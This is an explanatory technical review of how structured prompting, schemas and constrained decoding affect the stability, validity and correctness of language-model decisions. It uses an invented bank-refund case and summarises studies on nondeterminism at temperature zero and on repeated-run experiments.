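# Structured prompting as a partial remedy for unstable language-model decisions

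## Structured prompting and the kinds of instability it is meant to reduce

Structured prompting means instructing or forcing a language model to give its output in a fixed form, or to follow set steps before it answers. A language model is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and continues whatever text it receives. People chatting with a model can handle an answer in almost any form, but software needs a particular value in a particular place, and its owner usually wants the same case to get the same value each time. Models do not reliably meet either requirement unaided. Structured prompting is a common response because it requires few resources and leaves the model unchanged.

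### From tokens to a decision

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, point out that this holds even when the prompt asks only for a label such as 0 or 1. The model has no internal table of classes in which to look up the label.

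Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula for the probability of token *i*, where *y* is a token's score and *T* the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the token "refund" has a score of 2, "reject" has a score of 1, and these are the only candidates. At a temperature of 1, "refund" gets a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it gets 88%, and at 2 it gets 62%. The formula is undefined at 0, so at that setting software always picks the top-scoring token. Even then, identical requests can produce different answers, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude models, a temperature of 0 never guaranteed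 identical outputs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus versions reject any temperature other than the default. Developers who want steadier answers from those models have to change something other than the temperature, most obviously the prompt or the output format.

A decision pipeline is a sequence of software steps in which one or more model calls produce, check or pass on a decision. In an invented example, a hotel charged a bank customer's card $240 twice on 3 March. The customer phoned the bank about it on 20 March, heard nothing, and sent a written complaint on 12 April. The bank refunds a duplicate charge if the customer reports it within 30 days. The phone call came on day 17 and the letter on day 40, so the bank should refund the charge, but only the note of the phone call shows that the customer reported it in time.

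In the bank's pipeline, a first model call reads the file and proposes an action. Ordinary code then parses the answer, finding the action in the text and storing it. A second call checks the proposed action against the evidence in the file. If the evidence supports the action, code passes it to the payment system. If not, a third call tries to repair the decision or hands the file to an employee. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, uses the same order of decision, audit and escalation to test how damaged evidence affects complaint cases.

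### Three forms of structure

A format request is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a given format, with nothing enforcing it. For the hotel complaint it might read:

> Decide what the bank should do about the complaint below. Reply only with a JSON object containing "reason" (one sentence) and "action" (refund, reject, request_documents or escalate).

A model asked to reply in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, will usually comply, but it may open with a polite sentence that the parser cannot handle, or leave a field out. *Structured outputs*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the faults that can occur even with careful prompting.

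Constrained decoding removes most of those faults by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required format. The developer supplies a schema, a formal list of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. The prompt can then shrink to "Decide what the bank should do about the complaint below", with this schema sent alongside it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
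  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "action": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["refund", "reject", "request_documents", "escalate"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the mechanism. Software works out in advance which tokens are permitted at every point an output can reach. During generation, it looks up that list after each token and masks everything else. Suppose the model has just opened the "action" field, which permits four words, and without the mask would put 50% on "refund", 20% on "reject" and 30% on words that aren't permitted. The mask removes the 30%, and the software rescales the rest to 71% for "refund" and 29% for "reject", which leaves the ratio between those two words unchanged at that step.

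Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, distinguish format requests from constrained decoding, because a request acts through the prompt before generation begins, while constrained decoding masks disallowed tokens during generation. Commercial services can combine the two. When a developer supplies a schema, for example, Anthropic constrains decoding and automatically adds a system prompt explaining the expected format. Even with constrained decoding, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the task or reaches its length limit, and a fixed value may be capitalized differently from the schema.

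A step-by-step instruction governs the route to the answer and may leave the shape of the output fairly loose. It tells the model to write out reasoning, or follow named steps, before answering:

> Before you decide, write down (1) every date the customer contacted the bank, (2) the number of days from the charge to the earliest contact, and (3) what the refund rule requires. Then give the action on the last line.

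The model generates each token based on the text before it, so the dates and the day count become part of the input for the action. This is also why the schema above puts "reason" before "action".

Developers often combine the forms. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) includes a schema with one field for step-by-step reasoning and another for the final answer. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, prescribe five fields: the given facts, the inferences drawn from them, a code for emotional or priority signals, the action, and a reason linking the action to the rest. That schema fixes both a format and a set of steps, so an experimenter has to test them separately to learn which one caused an effect. However, Anthropic warns that a field requesting the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends requesting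 a short explanation instead.

### Instability and degradation

Run-to-run instability occurs when a model gives different outputs for the same input and settings. For example, the bank sends the hotel file twice with the same prompt and gets "refund" the first time and "request_documents" the second. Wording instability occurs when the output changes because someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. For example, an employee replaces "Decide what the bank should do about the complaint below" with "What action should the bank take on this complaint?", and the model's decision changes from a refund to a rejection.

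Barrie and colleagues compare repeating and rewording a prompt with older checks on human coders, who sort texts into categories for social scientists. Repeating a prompt is like giving the same coder the same texts again, and rewording it is like bringing in a second coder. Labels are most likely to change in cases near a boundary between categories, where two labels are plausible and a small shift in token probabilities can swap them.

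In sequential instability, decisions drift, reverse or worsen as turns or steps accumulate. Suppose the pipeline first receives only the customer's letter and answers "reject", because day 40 is too late. The call note arrives in the next message and should change the decision, but the rejection is now part of the text that the model continues, and the model may repeat it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, study this kind of situation by splitting an instruction into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn. In the opposite failure, the model correctly approves a refund, then rejects it after five more messages that add no new information. Because some changes of decision are correct, a count of reversals measures instability only where the relevant facts have stayed the same.

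Degradation is a loss of quality in what the model works from or with. One source is damaged evidence, which Rahman divides into compressed, missing and conflicting material. In the hotel case, a summarising step might compress the file to "customer complained of duplicate charge on 12 April". The call note could also be missing, or it could conflict with a second note that dates the same call to 20 April.

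A cluttered history is another source of instability. For example, the prompt may contain all the evidence, but only after forty earlier messages, including a draft rejection that an employee later withdrew.

The problem can also lie in the model on the provider's servers. A bad software update might cause it to garble dates even though the model's name and the bank's prompt stay the same. Ordinary updates can cause a milder version of this problem. Closed commercial models change over time, as *PromptResponse* (2026) notes, and a user may be unable to detect the change.

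Degradation does not always make answers vary. When the call note is missing, the letter is the only report in the file, so "reject" is the sensible reading on every run, and the bank consistently gets the wrong answer.

### Validity, stability and correctness

An output is valid if it meets its required format, whatever its content. A decision is stable if it repeats, and correct if it is the right one for the case. Ten runs on the complete hotel file could go like this:

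| What the ten runs return | Valid | Stable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed objects, six with "reject" and four with "request_documents" | Yes | No | No |
| The same sentence of prose each time, turning the claim down | No | Yes | No |
| Loose prose, seven times advising a refund and three times a rejection | No | No | In seven runs |
| Well-formed objects, all with "reject" | Yes | Yes | No |

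The columns are logically linked in only one direction. If a case has a single right action and every run finds it, the action must be the same in every run, though the wording around it may differ. But an action can repeat across runs without being right. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat stability as a check to make before testing accuracy, and say that a highly stable classifier can still be wrong.

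The well-formed, repeated rejection is probably the most troublesome outcome for the bank, because the parser accepts it and a second run gives the same answer. It is a valid-but-wrong output, which is a correctly formatted output with an incorrect answer. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example from a calendar task. When asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model produced a proper calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Calendar software would book it. Retrying after a parser error helps with broken JSON, but it doesn't help here because the entry causes no parser error.

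### Measures of stability

The strictest measure is exact agreement between runs. Atil and colleagues measure the share of questions on which all runs match, both in the raw text and in the parsed answer. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" match only after parsing. A pipeline that reads only the "action" field needs the parsed version. Exact-agreement figures from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable, because full agreement becomes less likely as runs are added. If each independent run of the hotel case had a 90% chance of returning "refund" and otherwise returned "reject", two runs would agree 82% of the time and ten runs only about 35% of the time. Raw agreement can also be high by chance when there are few options, so Barrie and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls to about 0 when runs agree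 no more than chance would produce.

Measuring similarity of meaning is more forgiving, which suits free text, where two good answers seldom match word for word. Lee and Park convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure how closely each list's direction matches that of the group's average, and then average the results. This score has two weaknesses for decisions. First, shared field names make answers look alike regardless of their content, so Lee and Park also calculate the score without field names. Second, the score can be high for two explanations of the 30-day rule that are worded almost identically, even if one ends in a refund and the other in a rejection.

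The decision flip rate is the share of repeated or continued trials in which the chosen action changes, regardless of the explanation. Researchers use it for different comparisons, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the trials. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) submits each case ten times and compares the repeats with the first answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) compares two wordings of a request. Lee and Park feed the model's first structured answer back to it and compare the action before and after. When repeats are compared with the first answer, the rate also depends on which answer came first. If eight of ten runs give "refund" and two give "reject", the rate is 22% when the first run was a refund and 89% when it was a rejection.

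None of these measures requires knowing the right answer, but the gap between the best and worst runs does, because it compares performance scores. Laban and Hayashi call this gap "unreliability" and distinguish it from "aptitude", the performance in the best case. Atil and colleagues calculate such a gap in two ways, and the results can differ widely. If one run gets only complaint A right and another gets only complaint B right, both score 50%, so the gap between their overall scores is zero. But taking the better answer to each complaint gives a score of 100%, and taking the worse answer gives 0%. A bank that looked only at the overall scores would see no instability, although the decision on each customer's complaint depended on the run.

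## What theory says a fixed format can and cannot change

Constrained decoding changes the probabilities used to pick each token, so researchers can calculate part of its effect on a decision without running an experiment. A format request or a step-by-step instruction can also change those probabilities, but nobody can calculate how from first principles, so researchers have to measure the effect.

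### Masking tokens and choosing whole outputs

Let $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that a model gives to the next token, $x_t$, after the prompt and the tokens written so far. Constrained decoding replaces it with

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,L(x_{<t}x_t)}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,L(x_{<t}v)}$$

Here $L$ equals 1 if some valid output begins with those tokens and 0 otherwise, so the numerator applies the mask and the division rescales the result.

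This rule checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, compared it with a different target, in which software picks among whole valid outputs in proportion to their original probability:

$$Q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,V(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,V(x')}$$

$V(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a complete, valid output and 0 otherwise. Sampling from $Q$ is called grammar-aligned decoding. One exact method is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output, but this is impractically slow when valid outputs are rare.

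*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the two rules give different probabilities. A format allows the string 00000 and any five-digit string of 0s and 1s that begins with 1, which makes 17 strings. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so $Q$ gives each string a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because both digits are legal at the start and the mask forces four more 0s after an initial 0. Park and colleagues saw the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time when unconstrained and only 30% of the time when masking enforced this format.

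The same thing can happen to a decision. Suppose a schema allows only "refund" and "reject_late". The model starts with "refund" 40% of the time and with "reject" 60% of the time. After "reject", it would continue with "_late" only one time in six and otherwise with "_no_record", which the schema doesn't allow. Masking forces every rejection to end in "_late", so the bank rejects the claim 60% of the time. $Q$ keeps the four-to-one ratio between "refund" (40%) and "reject_late" (10%), so the bank pays 80% of the time. $Q$ isn't obviously better here. The model was more likely to reject the claim, for a reason the schema left out, and $Q$ preserves the relative probabilities of exact strings rather than that overall preference.

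Exact sampling from $Q$ would require multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid output. That chance depends on every possible continuation, so software can only estimate it. Park and colleagues do so by sampling repeatedly and recording which openings failed to produce a valid output. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each format. On average, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to $Q$ than the distribution from plain masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, compared with up to 20 times as long for repeated sampling.

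The two rules give nearly the same probabilities when the schema has a few action names that the model would have used anyway. The distortion may also matter less than the mathematics suggests, since Lee and colleagues attribute most of the measured accuracy loss from formats to requesting the format rather than to the mask.

### Agreement between runs

Suppose a model answers a case with "approve" 46% of the time, "deny" 44% of the time and something malformed 10% of the time. The chance that two independent runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, counting "malformed" as a single outcome:

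$$0.46^2 + 0.44^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.415$$

Masking the malformed option raises the probability of "approve" to 51.1% and of "deny" to 48.9%. Two runs now agree about 50% of the time, which is more than eight percentage points higher than before but close to the minimum possible with two options. Every output parses, but the decision is still close to a coin toss. Discarding malformed answers and asking again would have produced the same probabilities.

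If the right answer is "approve" but a damaged file makes the model answer "deny" 95% of the time, two runs will agree 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), even though each run has a 95% chance of being wrong. A bank that monitored only agreement would conclude that the pipeline had improved.

Written reasoning can move the variation to an earlier step without removing it. In half of the runs on the hotel complaint, the model might mention the phone call in the "reason" field and then almost always refund. In the other half, it might overlook the call and almost always reject. The "reason" field would then nearly determine the "action" field, but two runs would still agree on the action only about half the time.

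### Why runs differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, software would pick "approve" in the first example every time if the scores were always the same, but they often vary. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes each score from a very large number of such sums.

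Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of addition changes between identical requests mostly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The bank's complaint can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. The paper argues that the usual explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly irrelevant because the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives identical results every time.

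Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show the probabilities at the point where two runs diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens' scores must be for the choice to change. They compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 choices changed, all with the top two scores within 0.05 of each other. "Approve" at 46% and "deny" at 44% are 0.044 apart on that scale, just inside the range, but only about 4% of choices within the range changed. The range depends on how precisely the hardware stores numbers. The disturbances were eight times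 larger in BF16, a common 16-bit format, than in the 16-bit format used for that comparison, and no choices changed in the 32-bit format FP32.

A single changed token can change the rest of an answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 distinct answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the number of distinct answers overstates how often a decision based on them would change.

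Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, come closer to counting decisions. They ran four models twice, with identical settings and no random sampling, on 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about evenly in both directions, so overall accuracy barely moved. Changes from one wrong answer to another didn't count. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that server load alone changed 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5%) to problems of the same kind. These rates are small for a single question, but they would matter to a bank with 100,000 complaints a year if its cases behaved similarly.

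Yuan and colleagues found larger effects when they tried 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of contest problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with about 1 point on a larger mathematics test. Reasoning models write long answers, so near-ties have more chances to occur.

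Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested models on financial tasks at a temperature of zero. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs in all 16 runs of each task, while GPT-OSS-120B reached a consistency of only 12.5%. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute the difference to size, but they tested only one model that large, and rounding does not in itself make a larger model less repeatable. They also had to fix the order in which a search step returned its documents. If that order varies, the model receives different input, and no change to its arithmetic will help.

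### What repeatable serving costs and what it leaves

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant serving, in which the server adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, processing time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the approach in the same month.

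Slow serving limited the use of repeatable output at first. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly used the method only for debugging and verification. By November 2026 the slowdown had shrunk. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token for the deterministic modes built into two serving programs, and 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. Rechecking only the near-ties takes less computation. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, made one 8-billion-parameter model fully repeatable by rechecking about 19% of its tokens. All of these methods require control of the server, which a customer of a commercial model service doesn't have.

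Batch invariance deals only with numerical variation. At temperatures above zero, an operator must also fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that numerical differences can affect the text at these temperatures too, most of all when probabilities are far from 0 and 1. Batch invariance does not reduce instability caused by wording. In Faghih and colleagues' tests without random sampling, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right in up to 16.4% of comparisons, while repeating it did so in 0.2% to 4.9%. If the model scores "approve" only slightly above "deny", a perfectly repeatable server will return "approve" every time without showing how close the decision was.

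Enforcing a schema by masking illegal tokens leaves the gap between two legal tokens unchanged, so it can't settle a near-tie between "approve" and "deny". It does prevent changes wherever only one token is legal, which covers much of the punctuation and many of the field names in a JSON object. A short output also contains fewer near-ties than a long one. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, independently of the others, a five-token label would differ between runs about 2% of the time and a 200-token explanation about 63% of the time. A schema that puts a long "reason" before the "action" loses some of the advantage of a short output.

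### Evidence that no longer exists

Information theory sets a limit that no format can lift, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the fact that decides a case, $E$ the evidence that reaches the pipeline and $Y$ the pipeline's output. If $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $E$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;E)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can preserve or lose information about the deciding fact, but it can't create any.

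A summarising step might reduce 100 complaints to the same line, "customer complained of duplicate charge on 12 April", even though 30 of the customers had phoned in time. The rest of the pipeline sees only that line, so it can't distinguish those 30 complaints from the other 70. Its most accurate option is to reject all 100, which is perfectly stable but right in only 70 cases. A stricter schema can't identify the 30, and neither can a second model call that checks the decision against the summary.

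The limit holds only while the evidence is the model's sole source for the fact. A step that looks up the bank's call records can supply the fact, and so can a check that reads the original file instead of the summary. Training may also have supplied a public fact, such as the year a law took effect, but training data is very unlikely to include one customer's phone call. The fact was also never lost if it appears elsewhere in the file, for instance if the letter mentions the call.

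The inequality also allows improvement when the evidence is intact. A model can overlook a date in the file, and an instruction to list every contact may lead it to use that date, even though the instruction adds no information about the case.

When the call note is missing, a schema helps most by including an option to request it. Suppose the model puts 60% on "request_documents", 25% on "reject" and 15% on "refund". If the schema allows only the last two, masking raises "reject" to 62.5% and "refund" to 37.5%. The format then forces a decision even though the most likely output was a request for more evidence.

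### Errors across many steps

If each step of a pipeline is right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps in a row are all right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A format improves this figure only by removing errors. If half of the errors are malformed outputs, and constrained decoding turns all of them into correct outputs, each step is right 99.5% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps right then rises to 61%. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the repaired outputs will be valid but wrong. If all the errors were already well formed, the chance stays at 37%.

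The independence assumption ignores how errors are distributed across cases. Two pipelines can each get 99% of steps right on average but differ widely in how many cases they complete without an error. If every case carries an independent 1% risk at every step, 37% of cases get through 100 steps without an error. If 99 cases in 100 never fail and the last fails at every step, 99% get through. Faghih and colleagues express this with the formula $\mathbb{E}_q[A_q^k]$, where $A_q$ is the chance of success on case $q$ and $k$ is the number of attempts that must all succeed. The formula raises each case's chance to the power $k$ before averaging, so the result depends on the spread between cases as well as the mean. On a test of tool calls, two of their models had nearly equal average success, but one was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five wordings of a request. The five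 wordings were separate attempts at one request rather than successive steps, but the same arithmetic applies.

The independence assumption also ignores any influence of one step on the next. In a real pipeline, a wrong date stays in the history and later steps may build on it, which makes further errors more likely. A checker that caught and corrected nine errors in ten would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected error to about 90%. However, a checker that reads the same damaged file will probably miss the errors that the damage caused. Experiments on long chains are needed to show which of these effects is larger in practice.

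### Predictions that experiments can test

- Enforcing a schema should nearly eliminate malformed outputs, and should raise agreement between runs mainly where malformed outputs were common. If agreement also rises among outputs that were already valid, the mask is unlikely to be the cause. The prompt probably changed too.

- At a temperature of zero, changes of decision should cluster in borderline cases. Longer written reasoning should make the text less repeatable, even if it makes the final action more so.

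- When someone removes the deciding evidence, accuracy should fall whatever the format, while agreement may hold steady or rise. A structured prompt that restored accuracy without fetching anything would be a sign that the fact was still somewhere in the input or in the model's training.

- A schema with an option to request documents or escalate should produce fewer wrong decisions on damaged files than one without it, at the price of more unfinished cases.

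- On long chains, a format should help in proportion to the share of errors that are errors of form. Success rates that fall faster than the compounding formula predicts would suggest that early errors cause later ones, and rates that fall more slowly would suggest that errors cluster in a few hard cases or that later steps correct them.

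## Repeated-run experiments on single decisions

In a repeated-run experiment, researchers send a model the same case several times and compare the answers. The result depends a good deal on whether they compare whole texts, labels, lists or actions.

### Similar answers and shared field names

Lee and Park tested whether a model answers more consistently when asked to sort its information before deciding. Their five-field schema asks the model to list facts, inferences (which they call heuristics) and emotional or priority signals before it chooses an action. They requested this format in the prompt but didn't enforce it. The experiments covered 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and produced 37,403 observations. In the basic comparison, each model answered each of eight scenarios ten times in free text and ten times with the schema.

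The scenarios, all in Korean, describe decisions in a student's daily life that have no objectively right answer. Lee and Park planned ten scenarios but dropped two after a pilot because they were too clear-cut for answers to vary. Answers to the remaining eight may therefore vary more than answers to a typical set of cases would.

With the schema, the average similarity score rose by 0.016 in 19 older models and by 0.021 in 12 newer ones. These gains are small in absolute terms, but free-text answers already scored about 0.95 out of 1, so the schema closed roughly a third of the remaining gap in the older models and two-fifths in the newer ones. The paper also reports the change as Hedges' g, which divides a difference between averages by the spread of the data. For the newer models g was 3.08, and statisticians commonly call 0.8 large. Each data point is one model's average over many answers,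 and these averages vary so little that a gain of 0.021 can be three times the spread.

The gain also depended on the model and on the measuring tool. Among the older models, it averaged 0.031 for OpenAI's GPT family and 0.001 for Anthropic's Claude family. It disappeared when Lee and Park replaced the measuring program, which turns text into numbers, with one that handles Korean less well.

A four-arm test on the 12 newer models separated the effect of the JSON format from that of sorting the information:

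| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Free text, no sorting | 0.960 |
| JSON, no sorting | 0.977 |
| Free text, with sorting | 0.981 |
| JSON, with sorting | 0.985 |

The large effect measured for JSON alone (g = 1.875) may overstate its benefit. The score covered whole answers, and shared field names and punctuation make any two JSON answers look partly alike.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the content of two answers has a similarity of *c*, and the field names add the same extra component to both, unrelated to the content and *a* times as long. The similarity becomes

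$$\frac{c + a^2}{1 + a^2}$$

If *c* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.5, the score rises to 0.92, even though the content of both answers hasn't changed. Real programs don't add the parts together this neatly, but shared text still raises the score.

Lee and Park then deleted the field names and JSON punctuation and measured similarity again on the remaining values. The gain from JSON alone disappeared, with g falling from 1.875 to −0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Asking for JSON had therefore made the format of the answers more similar, but not their content. The gain from sorting in free text fell only from 2.64 to 2.24.

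The remaining gain may also come from repeated text, which would not make the decision itself more repeatable. A model that has to list the given facts will copy many of the same details from the scenario each time, and deleting the field names does not remove them. If the free-text answers used "Fact", "Heuristic" and "Emotion" as headings, those may have stayed in too.

A separate score measured agreement among the chosen actions and averaged 0.69 in free text and 0.65 with the schema. A score of 1 means every run picked the same action. Lee and Park saw no consistent difference between the conditions on this score and left it out of their main analysis, though it is closer than text similarity to what a bank would want to know. They did find that newer models changed their action less often when given their own structured answers back, but that experiment tested sequential instability.

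### Scaffolding or content

Lee and Park tested whether any set of fields would raise the score as much as the real schema by giving the same 12 models three sham schemas, each about as complex as the real one. The first asked for a colour, an animal, the weather, a food and a mood, the second asked for a time, place, participant, activity and object, and the third used meaningless labels such as V, W and α. All three scored 0.962, compared with 0.952 for free text and 0.974 for the real schema. Of the total gain of 0.022, Lee and Park attribute 0.010 (45%) to scaffolding, the mere presence of named fields, and 0.012 (55%) to the content of the categories.

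This is hard to reconcile with the four-arm test, in which JSON alone contributed nothing once the field names were removed. The most likely explanation is that Lee and Park scored the sham answers with the field names left in. In the four-arm test, shared formatting alone produced a spurious gain of 0.017, more than the entire 0.010 credited to scaffolding. The entire 45% could therefore be a measurement artefact. Rescoring the sham answers without their field names would show how much of it is real.

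The 55% figure is more reliable because it compares one JSON schema with another, so the effect of the shared format should roughly cancel out. It still doesn't isolate the effect of content, because the sham fields, such as a colour or an animal, have nothing to do with the scenario. A model may fill them differently each time, which would lower the sham scores.

Another problem is that Lee and Park collected the sham answers in late April 2026 but reused free-text and real-schema answers from mid-March, and commercial models can change in five weeks. Even with the same models and scenarios, the free-text baseline differed between the two tests (0.960 and 0.952), by nearly as much as the supposed effect of scaffolding. After correction for multiple comparisons, the schema with meaningless labels did not differ significantly from free text or from the real schema. The paper discloses that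 one of its two authors has applied for patents on parts of the method.

The two tests are compatible if sorting information makes answers more similar but JSON alone does not. They provide little evidence for the 45/55 split.

### Tasks that repeat and tasks that drift

Comparing outputs character by character avoids inflated similarity, since shared field names can't make two different answers identical. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, did this in 480 runs: five models, three tasks and two temperatures, with 16 runs of each combination. In the retrieval task, software found passages in the annual reports of three large banks and the model answered a question about them. The summary task asked for a short client message in JSON with a fixed disclaimer. The remaining task asked for a database query in the language SQL. At a temperature of 0.2, the shares of identical outputs were:

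| Model | Retrieval answers | JSON summaries | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 25.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% |

At a temperature of 0.2, SQL queries stayed identical in four of the five models, while retrieval answers varied in all five. The exception on SQL was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the exception at a temperature of zero, where it scored 12.5% on all three tasks. Its higher SQL score of 31.3% at 0.2 is probably noise, because the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely with so few runs.

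Khatchadourian and Franco recommend structured tasks where consistency matters most, but their design can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the task. One of their SQL prompts, "Compute total amount across all transactions", has few natural answers in SQL, while a request to list Citigroup's main risk factors has many in English. The outputs probably differ in length as well, and a longer answer gives two runs more places to diverge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen took 0.7 seconds to produce an SQL query, 1.4 for a client message and 2.8 for a retrieval answer, though some of the extra time may have gone into reading the retrieved passages.

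Isolating the format's effect requires asking the same model the same question with and without it, as Lee and Park did. The IBM study also checked whether each SQL query's result was within 5% of a known total. That check ran after the model had written the query, so it can't explain why the wording repeated.

Exact comparison counts harmless rewording as drift, so Khatchadourian and Franco also counted changes in numbers and citations. For Qwen's retrieval answers at a temperature of 0.2, the share of runs with such a change ranged from 0% to 37.5%, so at least some of the drift affected facts that a bank would have to check.

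To keep the retrieved passages in a fixed order, the IBM software sorted them by relevance, then by the priority of their source section, then by two fixed identifiers. It is unclear how much this sorting contributed to consistency. Khatchadourian and Franco blame changes in retrieval order for some of the drift in earlier runs, but they report in their appendix that different orders did not affect consistency at a temperature of zero.

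### Prescribing the reasoning

In *CAST*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's answers more stable by constraining the reasoning that leads to them. They worked on tables with a column of free text, such as customer reviews, which the model must summarise into themes or label row by row. If a model labels a review "Customer Service" in one run and "Support Team" in the next, any chart that groups reviews by label changes too.

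Xie and colleagues use a prompt that lays out the steps of the analysis and has the model write down intermediate results, such as the subject area and a list of topics, before it gives the summary, all in a single call. They ran each of 32 summarising tasks ten times at a temperature of zero and compared all 45 pairs of runs for each task. Two other models matched the bullet points in each pair of summaries and rated how close they were in meaning. Those ratings make up 90% of a stability score out of 10, and agreement in the order of the bullet points makes up the rest.

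For DeepSeek-V3.2, the score rose from 8.15 to 9.47, the 16.2% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. GPT-5.2 rose only from 9.24 to 9.39 and Gemini-3-Flash from 9.80 to 9.93, as both were already close to the maximum. DeepSeek scored 9.46 when it wrote out intermediate results without the prescribed steps, so the steps added almost nothing. In row labelling, where the model also had to devise the labels, the gains were 0.36 for DeepSeek, 0.20 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini. Accuracy also rose, by between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points, on a labelling task with known answers.

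The score has two weaknesses. First, it rewards a consistent order of bullet points, and the prompt contains rules for ordering them. Xie and colleagues reply that users see a reshuffled dashboard as unstable, and that order counts for only 10% of the score. Order can therefore add up to one point, which is too little to explain DeepSeek's gain of 1.32 but more than enough to explain the other two models' gains of 0.15 and 0.13. Second, the ratings cover only bullet points that have a counterpart in the other run, so if each of two summaries has a theme that the other lacks, the missing themes don't lower the score.

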